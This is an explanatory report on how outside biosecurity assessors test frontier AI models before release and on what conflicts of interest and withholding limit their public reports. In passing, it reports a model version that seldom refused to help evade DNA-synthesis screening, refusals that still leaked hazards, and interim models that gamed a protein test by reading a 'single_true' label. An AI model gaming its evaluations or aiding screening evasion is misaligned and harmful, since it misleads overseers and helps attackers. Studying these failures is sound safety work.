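# Biosecurity testers hired by AI developers, and what they may say in public

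## What outside biological testing is and why its results are withheld

Before releasing each major new model, the leading AI companies test how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. They run most of these tests themselves. For the rest, they bring in outside specialist firms, nonprofits and occasionally individual scientists, who work on the unreleased model under an agreement with the company. This report calls the company that trains and releases a model its developer, and an outsider working under such an agreement a contracted assessor, whether paid or not.

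An assessor's results go to the developer first. Some later become public in the developer's launch report or the assessor's own report, but others never do. Readers may therefore see a safety claim and an outsider's endorsement of it, but only part of the evidence behind either.

### Biological uplift

Developers fear uplift, the amount by which a model raises a person's ability to cause biological harm above what that person could do without it. For example, a model that only reproduces what is in a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook.

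In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company was less concerned about wholly new biological threats than about untrained people reproducing what experts already know how to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now uses two thresholds. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both of those models meet the level it calls High for biological and chemical capability.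 Both companies therefore already accept that their best models could give some dangerous help, but it remains an open question how much they could give, to whom, and whether the safeguards hold.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biology when a general-purpose model could assist with many other crimes. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered the material barriers that used to stop people.

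The same article describes how Anthropic measured uplift directly. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. That study tested only written plans, and Anthropic saw no uplift in a small laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and basic protocols. However, the internet-only participants in that trial did surprisingly well, and eight people are too few to settle much.

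Most tests are more indirect than this. NTI, a security nonprofit that convenes a working group on biological evaluations, distinguishes tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and how AI access changes human performance, and says that none of them directly measures biological risk (NTI, 2026). Even if a developer published every result, someone would still have to judge what the results mean outside the test.

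### A test before release, and the system card

A recent example is the nonprofit SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its team received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions of the model on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, eighteen days after first getting access, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's public account appeared on 2 December, about two weeks after the release.

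In that time SecureBio did four kinds of work:

- It ran sets of difficult questions about biology and laboratory practice. On one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, an early version of the model scored about 61% on the questions it answered, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.
- It set the model longer tasks to carry out alone, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool, or getting a sequence past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch hazardous orders.
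- It measured how often the model refused hazardous biology questions and how often it answered harmless ones.
- Its virologists questioned the model by hand.

The public usually first hears about outside biological testing in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, for example, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including biological risk. Anthropic states in the card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that outside evaluators' input fed into its risk determinations and its decision to launch. The developer writes the card, including the account of what outsiders found, which is often a summary. Developers also differ widely in how much they disclose about their methods. A card describes the model at launch, but SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same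 model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. For this reason, SecureBio now repeats its refusal test after release.

### Versions that only the developer can supply

Developers typically train a commercial model to refuse dangerous requests and also run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan the conversation and block harmful material. A tester who gets only refusals learns that the safeguards worked on those prompts, but little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

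For this reason, assessors ask for a helpful-only model, a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company produces this behaviour through post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a finished model responds. The GPT-6.2 reports use "railfree" for a variant with the biological safeguards removed.

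Assessors also work on pre-release checkpoints, versions of a model that the developer saves and shares before launch. These may differ from the version the public gets. In SecureBio's autumn test, with the outer classifiers switched off, the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening task, although earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which sent an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout. A statement that "outside testers found the model refuses such requests" would have been wrong about one configuration in October and right about its replacement in November, so readers need the version and date to know what the statement covers.

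Only the developer can provide these versions. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay on the developer's computers, and customers can use only the model with its safeguards. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone can retrain them to drop their refusals once the developer has published the weights. Before launch, though, the developer controls those too. Some developers offer certain customers a version with looser safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic sells in two forms. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted form, and Anthropic decides which of them qualify.

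Developers set the terms of access, which commonly include a nondisclosure agreement. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio complains that access varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on what assessors find.

### Three reasons to withhold a result

The first reason for withholding results is that the details are dangerous. A test of whether a model can supply a missing laboratory step may produce a transcript containing that step if the model succeeds. Specialists use the term "information hazard" for true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. SecureBio withholds such material under its published principles, and consults academics, civil society and governments on what counts as an information hazard.

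Developers also withhold results to protect commercially confidential information. An assessor may see an unannounced model, its raw outputs, or details of how its safeguards work. A developer has ordinary business reasons to keep these from competitors, and those reasons need not involve biology.

The last reason is that publication would spoil the test. Once questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memory. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and plants marker strings in its tests to detect leaks. It also reports overall statistics, withholding details from developers as well as the public, so that developers cannot tune a model to individual tasks.

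Each of these is a good reason to withhold some results, but rarely all of them. SecureBio published the railfree model's score on the DNA-screening task, 69.8%, and nobody could learn how to evade screening from that percentage. A finding can also be unwelcome to a developer without being hazardous, secret or useful for cheating on the next test. To an outsider, a gap in a report looks the same whatever caused it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, is public in a redacted version, and readers depend on whoever made the cuts to explain them honestly.

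### First, second and third parties

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, distinguishes three kinds of assessment. Developers carry out first-party assessments themselves, and contractors carry out second-party ones. Third-party assessment draws on a much larger and more varied pool of people, and its independence benefits from "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". In common usage, "third-party" covers all outside testing, including contractors' work that the report would class as second-party.

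OpenAI uses the term "third party assessors" for outsiders who sign its nondisclosure agreements and whose publications it reviews and approves. It offers all of them compensation, which some decline. By the California report's standard, they seem to be second parties, and declining compensation would not entirely change that, because they would still be under contract with OpenAI. The term can lead readers to assume that assessors are free to speak when they may not be, though OpenAI's looser usage need not be dishonest, since "third party" can simply mean "somebody other than us".

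Researchers with no tie to the developer, the stricter kind of third party, can generally test only what the public can use. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often forbid even that and threaten to ban those who try. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. At least for closed models, these researchers are the most free to publish but cannot see the helpful-only version, and those who have seen it have usually signed an agreement limiting what they may say. Bommasani and colleagues do not propose ending contracted testing, but they ask developers to state how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they may speak freely about what they found.

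### Two experts and one verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives an example of outside biological testing whose detailed results were withheld, in a passage reproduced by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw sensitive information about existing and novel biological threats out of a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra. The experts worked in a secure environment and shared no details beyond the testing group. OpenAI withheld the specific findings, saying that publishing them could itself be a safety risk, but it published the overall verdict from the experts' internal report: the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

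All of this may be right, and the reason for secrecy is plausible, since a list of promising ideas for new pathogens is a clear information hazard. The exercise was also a pilot, and OpenAI published other biological results in the same card. Still, an outsider can check almost nothing about the exercise. In the passage, OpenAI does not name the two experts or say whether it paid them, and nobody outside can see whether the rest of their report contained reservations. OpenAI also told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, in imitation of an adversary without specialist knowledge, so their verdict is weaker evidence about what a skilled adversary could extract.

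SecureBio tested the same model that autumn and published its test dates, the configurations it used, many of its scores and a problem it found that OpenAI had to fix. Both exercises count as outside expert testing, and a press summary could describe them identically. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know who tested the model and in what role, who paid, what the contract allowed the assessor to publish, what the developer's review changed, and what was left out and why.

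## Finding out who tested the model and in what role

An organisation can appear in a system card because it wrote test questions, ran a test, or had its scientists question the model by hand. What it knows depends on which of these it did. SecureBio has two roles in the biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI put 322 of SecureBio's virology questions to the model and reported the score itself. SecureBio also tested the model by its own methods, and OpenAI summarised the findings. SecureBio could confirm scores in that section only for the tests it ran.

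### The organisations behind the names

SecureBio is the outside organization named most often in biological testing. In 2026 it tested at least four OpenAI models before release, beginning with a week-long assessment of GPT-5.5 in April. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a wider range of work. Mueller is SecureBio's executive director, and Donoughe leads its AI team, which tripled in size during 2025. The team writes benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), measures how well human experts do on them, checks the quality of other evaluations and carries out full pre-release assessments.

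Mueller and Donoughe also report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks and evaluations in their model cards or risk frameworks. Such a citation shows that the developer used or referred to a SecureBio test, but not that SecureBio had access to the developer's model.

SecureBio has also helped build safeguards by giving developers training datasets and lists of dangerous topics, which they used to filter the training data for several frontier models. If SecureBio later tests one of those models, it is partly checking its own work, which financial auditors generally try to avoid. Mueller and Donoughe do not name the models, so readers cannot tell which assessments, if any, this affects.

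Gryphon Scientific was a research and policy consultancy that advised governments and companies on biosafety and biosecurity for about two decades. The US National Institutes of Health commissioned it to analyse the risks and benefits of experiments that could make influenza viruses and coronaviruses more dangerous. Gryphon now works as part of Deloitte Consulting, according to Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*. OpenAI still credits "Gryphon Scientific" in its September 2026 card, for a set of questions the two companies built together. Queries about those questions would now have to go to Deloitte.

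Some of the other organisations named supply data or tasks and do not specialise in biosecurity. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an evaluation from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, questions adapted from a public benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse, and unpublished measurements from Velocity Bio, which produces laboratory data for drug discovery.

Readers should also check which risk an outsider tested. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that testing by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about automated AI research. In the next sentence, Anthropic gives its judgement on chemical and biological weapons, which it calls much less clear than for previous models. METR's agreement does not cover that judgement. Anthropic credits METR with the same kind of testing in its later card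 for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Six roles

The table shows what an assessor learns from each kind of work. One organisation may do several kinds for the same model.

| Role | What the assessor can vouch for | What it cannot vouch for from that work alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a test that the developer runs | How it wrote the questions, and how human experts scored on them | The model's reported score |
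| Building tasks jointly with the developer | Whether the tasks reflect real laboratory problems | The model's performance, unless it also did the grading |
| Running tests on the model | The results for the version it received | That the public received the same version |
| Probing by hand | What its experts obtained from the model in the time they had | What other people would obtain, or how often |
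| Reviewing the developer's method | Whether the method suits the question | Results it did not reproduce |
| Running a trial with human participants | How people performed with and without the model | Whether anyone could carry out a real attack |

OpenAI sorts its outside testing into three categories. In what OpenAI calls an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and makes its own claim about a capability. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI measured a risk and interpreted the results. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their field and record their judgements in a survey.

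These categories are helpful but do not show who ran a particular test. OpenAI gives SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as an example of an independent evaluation, yet OpenAI also runs SecureBio's virology questions itself. Readers have to check the sentence that reports the score to find out who ran the test, because a benchmark's name only identifies who wrote it.

### Who can vouch for a score

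GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% when OpenAI ran the 322 virology questions. The model refuses some questions it might be able to answer, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound of 63.11% by counting every refusal as correct. When SecureBio ran its test, the model scored 57.8% on the questions it answered.

The difference between OpenAI's two figures implies that the model refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those out, as SecureBio does, would make OpenAI's result roughly 60%, still about two points above SecureBio's 57.8%. A different checkpoint, different settings or chance could explain the gap, and it is too small to change anyone's view of the model. But it shows that even SecureBio, which wrote the questions, can't work out what OpenAI's run produced. SecureBio can vouch only for its own figure and has to rely on OpenAI for the others.

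OpenAI is also partly responsible for the pass mark. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to take the test, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and used it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. It treats a higher score as an indication of High capability, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. SecureBio can defend the experts' scores, but it was OpenAI that judged beating four in five experts on these questions to be the right point at which to worry.

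OpenAI ran four tests of this kind for the High level, and GPT-6 Astra scored above the threshold on three. Two of those three used outside questions, one set from SecureBio on virology and the other built with Gryphon. A press report could accurately say that OpenAI rated the model using tests from two respected biosecurity organisations, but not that either organisation had confirmed the result.

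### Tasks built together

Gryphon's set has 60 multiple-choice questions covering five stages of making a biological weapon. They test tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually learn by doing the work or from colleagues who have done it. OpenAI has never published the questions, so Gryphon's former staff are among the few outsiders who could say whether they are good.

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on this set, well below the pass mark of 80%. With refusals counted as correct, it scored 90%, which is above the mark. The difference is 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, which seems right to me only because any early-warning test should lean toward caution.

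 Gryphon's part in writing the questions gives it no way to confirm either figure.

When an outsider supplies only data, the developer is responsible for even more of the test. Velocity Bio provided measurements of how 411 small mutations change the behaviour of a human protein. OpenAI turned them into a prediction task and set a provisional pass mark of 0.60, where 1 is perfect prediction. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. Velocity Bio can vouch for its measurements, but it was OpenAI that inferred from the poor predictions that the model probably can't design a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI presents the task only as a proxy.

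A test that OpenAI has since retired shows why it matters who holds the records of a run. The model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model was not supposed to know that. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions had worked it out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". Someone who had supplied only the protein data could not have noticed this.

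### Running the tests and questioning the model

An assessor that runs a test can see how the model reached its score. When SecureBio tested a helpful-only GPT-6 Astra on evading DNA-synthesis screening, one response was the first it had seen earn full marks on both grading criteria. SecureBio's experts then read the response and doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice, which the score alone would not have shown.

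Similarly, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a hazardous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. This is less dangerous than full compliance, but the advice might still apply to a harmful sequence. A refusal rate can't show this, and a developer's one-line summary might easily leave it out.

SecureBio says that it kept control of its methods in that assessment, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. It has less control over what it receives. SecureBio worked with several checkpoints, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the main results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". SecureBio had to rely on that statement, which presumably came from OpenAI. After the model's limited release, it could check some behaviour itself by running its refusal test. GPT-5.6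 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

Manual probing picks up things that fixed questions miss, but it is harder to repeat. SecureBio's virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians questioned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that did not refuse requests. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, meaning work with both legitimate and harmful applications, but that a human still had to make up for its weak judgement. As experts themselves, they are well placed to describe how the model helps other experts.

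OpenAI gave a harder task to the specialists it recruited to probe ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They devised their own biological scenarios, worked through them with a helpful-only model, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice score is an estimate and may be wrong, since an expert may fill in a missing step without noticing, or underrate advice that a beginner would find invaluable. OpenAI distinguishes this exercise from red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, so the experts' scores are weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

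### Checking a method without repeating the work

Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the computing infrastructure and expertise for large-scale adversarial fine-tuning, which means retraining a model to make it as capable of harm as possible. OpenAI therefore did this itself with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to test whether someone with harmful aims could retrain it to the High level in biology or cybersecurity.

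OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the work instead of repeating it. Over several weeks, it gave them details of the retraining and records of the model's attempts at the tests. The assessors returned structured recommendations, some of which led OpenAI to change the final retraining process. In its published paper and system card, OpenAI said which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

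This is a sensible use of outside expertise, because a weak attempt at retraining would make the model look safer than it is, and a specialist can spot one from the plan and the records. The published list of rejected advice also lets readers judge some of the disagreements for themselves. However, the reviewers worked from material that OpenAI produced and shared. They can say that the method was sound and that the evidence they saw supported the conclusion, but not what a separate team starting from the same weights would have found.

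### A trial with human participants

The best-documented early example of shared work is a trial that OpenAI ran with Gryphon and published in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which could refuse them.

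With access to GPT-4, experts averaged 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and stressed that the trial measured access to information, not the ability to build anything.

Several parties did the work behind that sentence:

- **Design.** OpenAI set the overall design, including the comparison with the internet alone. Gryphon's specialists wrote the five tasks and the grading rubrics, and Gryphon trained the participants.
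- **Grading.** A virologist from Gryphon with more than ten years' experience in assessing dual-use threats scored the answers. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them again with an automated grader. The human graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4.
- **Conclusion.** OpenAI published the article on its own website and wrote it in its own voice. The 13 listed authors include Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's managing director. OpenAI does not say who drafted which part.

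Gryphon could therefore vouch for much more here than it could for the multiple-choice score in 2026. Its staff had seen the answers and graded them blind, and its head had put his name to the article. This is good evidence that the scores were fair.

"No significant effect" and "a significant gain in total accuracy" are both defensible summaries of this trial, but they give different impressions of GPT-4. With about 25 people in each arm, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects. OpenAI also made many comparisons and applied a Bonferroni correction, which limits false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that, since it would not have needed the correction. OpenAI argues elsewhere that missing a real danger may be much worse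 than a false alarm, which is a reason to take the footnote seriously.

Outsiders can redo the statistics using the raw data OpenAI released, but they can't redo the grading because OpenAI withheld the rubrics and all but one of the tasks as information hazards.

A more recent case shows how much other researchers can add when they have the underlying records. In 2025 an organisation called Active Site ran a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models, and the models gave them little advantage. One explanation was that the novices lacked hands-on skill that text cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that newer models did better. These findings,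 which nobody could have learned from the trial's headline figures, make the original result less reassuring about later models.

### When the name or the role is missing

Developers also rely on people they do not identify. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the pass marks for GPT-6 Astra on three of its new biology tests. It does not name the experts or report their answers alongside the pass marks, so readers cannot tell whether most of them wanted a lower mark. An unnamed academic supplied the measurements for one of those tests, on how bat coronaviruses enter the cells of other mammals.

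Anonymity can be justified, since a scientist known to have looked for new biological threats with an unrestricted model could become a target for people who want the answers. But it also prevents readers from looking up the tester's publications, checking for ties to the developer, finding out whether the same few people advise every company, or asking the tester whether the published summary is fair. Developers could fill most of these gaps without naming anyone. In the 2024 trial, OpenAI described its main grader's employer, degree and years of experience without identifying the person, and it could describe the 14 experts in the same way.

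Model cards sometimes name a tester without making its role clear. The GPT-6.2 card includes "Sequitur Research's exploratory lab automation evaluation", in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms without further guidance. It is unclear from the passage that Turner reproduces whether Sequitur ran the simulation or built it for OpenAI to run. If Sequitur ran the simulation, it could confirm the result, but if it only built the simulation, it could confirm only that the simulation was realistic.

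OpenAI adds that it has no threshold for a concerning result on this test. In the biology part of the card, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to assess the High and Critical levels from "additional informational assessments". It helps to check which heading an outsider's work comes under, because even careful work may have had little bearing on the developer's decision.

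## Following the money

Developers often pay for assessments of their models, which may give an assessor a reason to describe the results gently even if it ran its own tests on the right version. Payment does not make a finding false, and few specialists can afford to test frontier models for free. But much of an assessment depends on judgement, such as which result to put in the first paragraph, how strongly to word a concern, and whether an odd transcript deserves two more days of work. Money can influence those choices without anyone lying, and readers who see only the published text are unlikely to notice.

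### Fees, credits and gifts

The simplest arrangement is a fee. OpenAI offers assessors direct payment, credits towards the cost of using its models, or both, and says that payment never depends on the results. Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models, states in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it refuses any job whose pay depends on the outcome. SecureBio refuses such jobs too.

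The rule does not protect the next contract, though. Suppose an assessor hopes for $1 million of further work from a developer and thinks a harsh report would lower its chance of getting that work by ten percentage points. The harsh report would then cost it $100,000 in expected revenue, even if the developer pays for the current job in full. The developer doesn't have to threaten anything, because it can choose another assessor next time without explaining why. The pressure a fee creates therefore depends mostly on how much future work is at stake and how easily the developer could replace the assessor. SecureBio's series of OpenAI assessments in 2026 shows that repeat work is already normal in this business.

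Some assessors charge only enough to cover their costs. SecureBio does this with some companies and charges nothing for other engagements. An assessor that makes no profit on a contract has less reason to seek repeat work. But those costs include salaries, and a team that has grown as fast as SecureBio's needs more engagements or grants to keep everyone employed.

Free use of models is also a form of payment. METR, which has not accepted funding from AI companies, uses "significant free tokens" from them for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge. METR could buy them with enough donations, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, so even an assessor that refuses every payment still needs the developer's goodwill.

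Donations from a developer's staff are harder to judge. Employees give their own money, and the company may know nothing about it. But many of them hold shares in their employer, and an assessor might reasonably wonder whether they would keep giving if it published something damaging to the company. SecureBio has received funding from Anthropic employees and also evaluates Anthropic's models.

### Who refuses what

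These organisations draw the line in quite different places.

| Source of money | Apollo Research | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for an assessment | Yes, at fair market value | No | Costs only, or nothing |
| Other grants from a developer it tests | No | No | Its detection division has one from OpenAI's foundation |
| Donations from developers' staff | Not mentioned in its published norms | No, for staff of frontier companies | Yes |

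Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It charges for its work but refuses grants or investments from any organisation it tests or expects to test. It also takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. Accepting fees but not grants makes sense, because a fee pays for a specified piece of work at a price that others can compare, while a grant depends on the giver's continued goodwill.

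METR goes further and is funded by donations, mostly from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It says that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. But it therefore depends on philanthropists, who have views of their own and can lose interest. METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, so its payment policy, the strictest of the three, does not apply to most biological testing.

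OpenAI's offer to pay everyone suits the first approach better than the second. It lets small organisations that could not otherwise afford it take part. It also means readers cannot assume that an assessor did or did not take OpenAI's money.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

SecureBio's two divisions are AI, which tests models, and Detection, which is building an early-warning system for pandemics. Detection sequences the DNA and RNA in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance what to look for, so it could notice an engineered pathogen that nobody has seen before. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave Detection $17.2 million to expand this system and get results faster.

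The Foundation is separate from the company that makes ChatGPT, but its endowment is a stake of about a quarter in the company, and their boards are almost identical. The talks began in May 2025 with a member of OpenAI's national security policy staff. He and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, later left the company for the Foundation and continued the talks there.

The Foundation's grant is large by SecureBio's standards, at more than twice the total of three earlier grants to SecureBio listed by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Those grants were $4 million over three years for general support, $3.43 million for the sequencing programme, and $570,000 for a related early-warning project.

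In April 2026, SecureBio's AI team tested GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI paid for the assessment while its sister foundation was still deciding whether to make a far larger payment to the other half of SecureBio, and the AI team's leaders knew about both. The application had looked promising for months, which is when an applicant has the most reason to avoid annoying a funder. The AI team still published a critical report, including a finding that some of the model's apparent refusals gave away the dangerous information anyway.

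The SecureBio employee who negotiated the grant considers that report the best evidence of the AI team's independence. He also points to safeguards in how SecureBio is organised. When it announced the grant, SecureBio said that the AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables from Detection, and that the money would not influence what it says about any company's models. Neither OpenAI nor the Foundation gained any formal control over SecureBio's public statements. The Foundation asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they would protect the AI team from the Foundation's influence.

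The GPT-5.5 report is good evidence against outright suppression, but it is only one report, and nobody can compare it with what the same team would have written with no grant pending. Separate budgets help less than they might, because both divisions belong to one organisation, whose executive director would have to deal with the consequences of a lost grant whichever division caused it.

The employee who negotiated the grant doesn't expect open pressure. If it came, he says, he would make it public and resign if he had to. He worries more about a slow drift, in which assessors become a little more generous each time without anyone asking them to. Drift is very hard to see from outside, because each report can be defensible on its own. Assessors might even overcorrect, and treat a paying developer more harshly than the evidence warrants to show that they can. He also considers the ordinary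 assessment fee a closer tie than the grant, since nothing separates the assessors from the fee. That seems right, so the fee deserves more of a reader's attention than the grant, even though it is less newsworthy.

His largest concern about the grant is that OpenAI might point to the Foundation's generosity when critics ask the company for more expensive precautions. This concern has little to do with SecureBio's reports.

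Apollo's rule would prevent this situation, at least if a company's foundation counts as the company. But Detection's work could save lives whoever pays for it, and $17.2 million is hard to replace. A less drastic remedy is for an assessor to find customers who are not developers, since each one makes it easier to survive the loss of a developer. SecureBio has some. The European Commission's AI Office chose it, as part of a consortium, to develop evaluations of biological threats. SecureBio (2026) described this as its second major government contract, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

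### Ties that a funding statement can miss

SecureBio promises to disclose its funding, or the lack of it, in every public report, along with other relevant conflicts of interest. The promise is useful because anyone can check it. A reader of the GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol report can look for a sentence saying who paid, and ask SecureBio if there isn't one.

In April 2026, readers of a funding statement limited to the assessment itself would have learned that OpenAI had paid SecureBio's costs, but not about the grant under discussion. A better statement would include the payer, the form of payment, and whether any other part of the organisation receives or is seeking money from the developer or its foundation.

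When a specialist team belongs to a large firm, the firm's business with a developer matters more than the team's own. Gryphon's former staff now work within Deloitte. A consultancy of that size may advise a developer, help its clients to install the developer's products, or buy those products for its own employees, and any of these could be worth far more than a contract to write biology questions. The history of auditing is a good reason to check for such ties. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud.

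Other large consultancies are now entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic arranged with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Readers of an evaluation from such a firm should find out what else it sells to the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as US law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients.

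Assessors' past and future jobs can create conflicts of interest that don't appear in records of who paid them. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, as regulators sometimes do. They add that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may hold shares they cannot yet sell. Taking those people off particular evaluations deals with the shares, but hopes of a future job are harder to address, especially in biosecurity, where a handful of organisations employ most of the people who can do this work.

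### Auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence that payment distorts reports comes from an unrelated field, factory pollution auditing in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator.

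Auditors, plants and the regulator in Gujarat all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the state already had strict safeguards. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

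The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued as before. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees for each audit in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
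- In the second year they paid auditors according to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare both groups' reports with true readings. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Plants under the new system responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest cut their emissions the most.

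Nine audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each firm with itself, and they found that the same firms reported more honestly when the plant did not choose and pay them. This may be the study's most useful result for AI testing, because developers and assessors often defend their arrangements by pointing to the integrity of the people involved.

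The analogy has limits. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. They argue that the changes depended on one another. With higher pay but no surprise checks, for instance, a plant could still have bribed its auditor. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

AI biosecurity differs from Gujarat's audit market in ways that should make fraud rarer, so Gujarat's 29% rate of false reports should not be applied to biosecurity assessments. Many Gujarat audits sold for less than they cost to do, and their main reader was a regulator who mostly ignored them. SecureBio publishes reports under its own name for specialists, and would be much less useful to everyone, including developers, if those specialists stopped believing it.

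The AI case is also worse because the results are harder to check. An engineer could visit a Gujarat factory ten days after the auditor and measure the same chimney, but a second team could repeat a biological assessment only if the developer supplied the same version of the model again. Much of the result is also a matter of opinion. If an assessor calls an ability "moderate" when a colleague would have said "substantial", the report is not plainly false in the way that an auditor's wrong number is.

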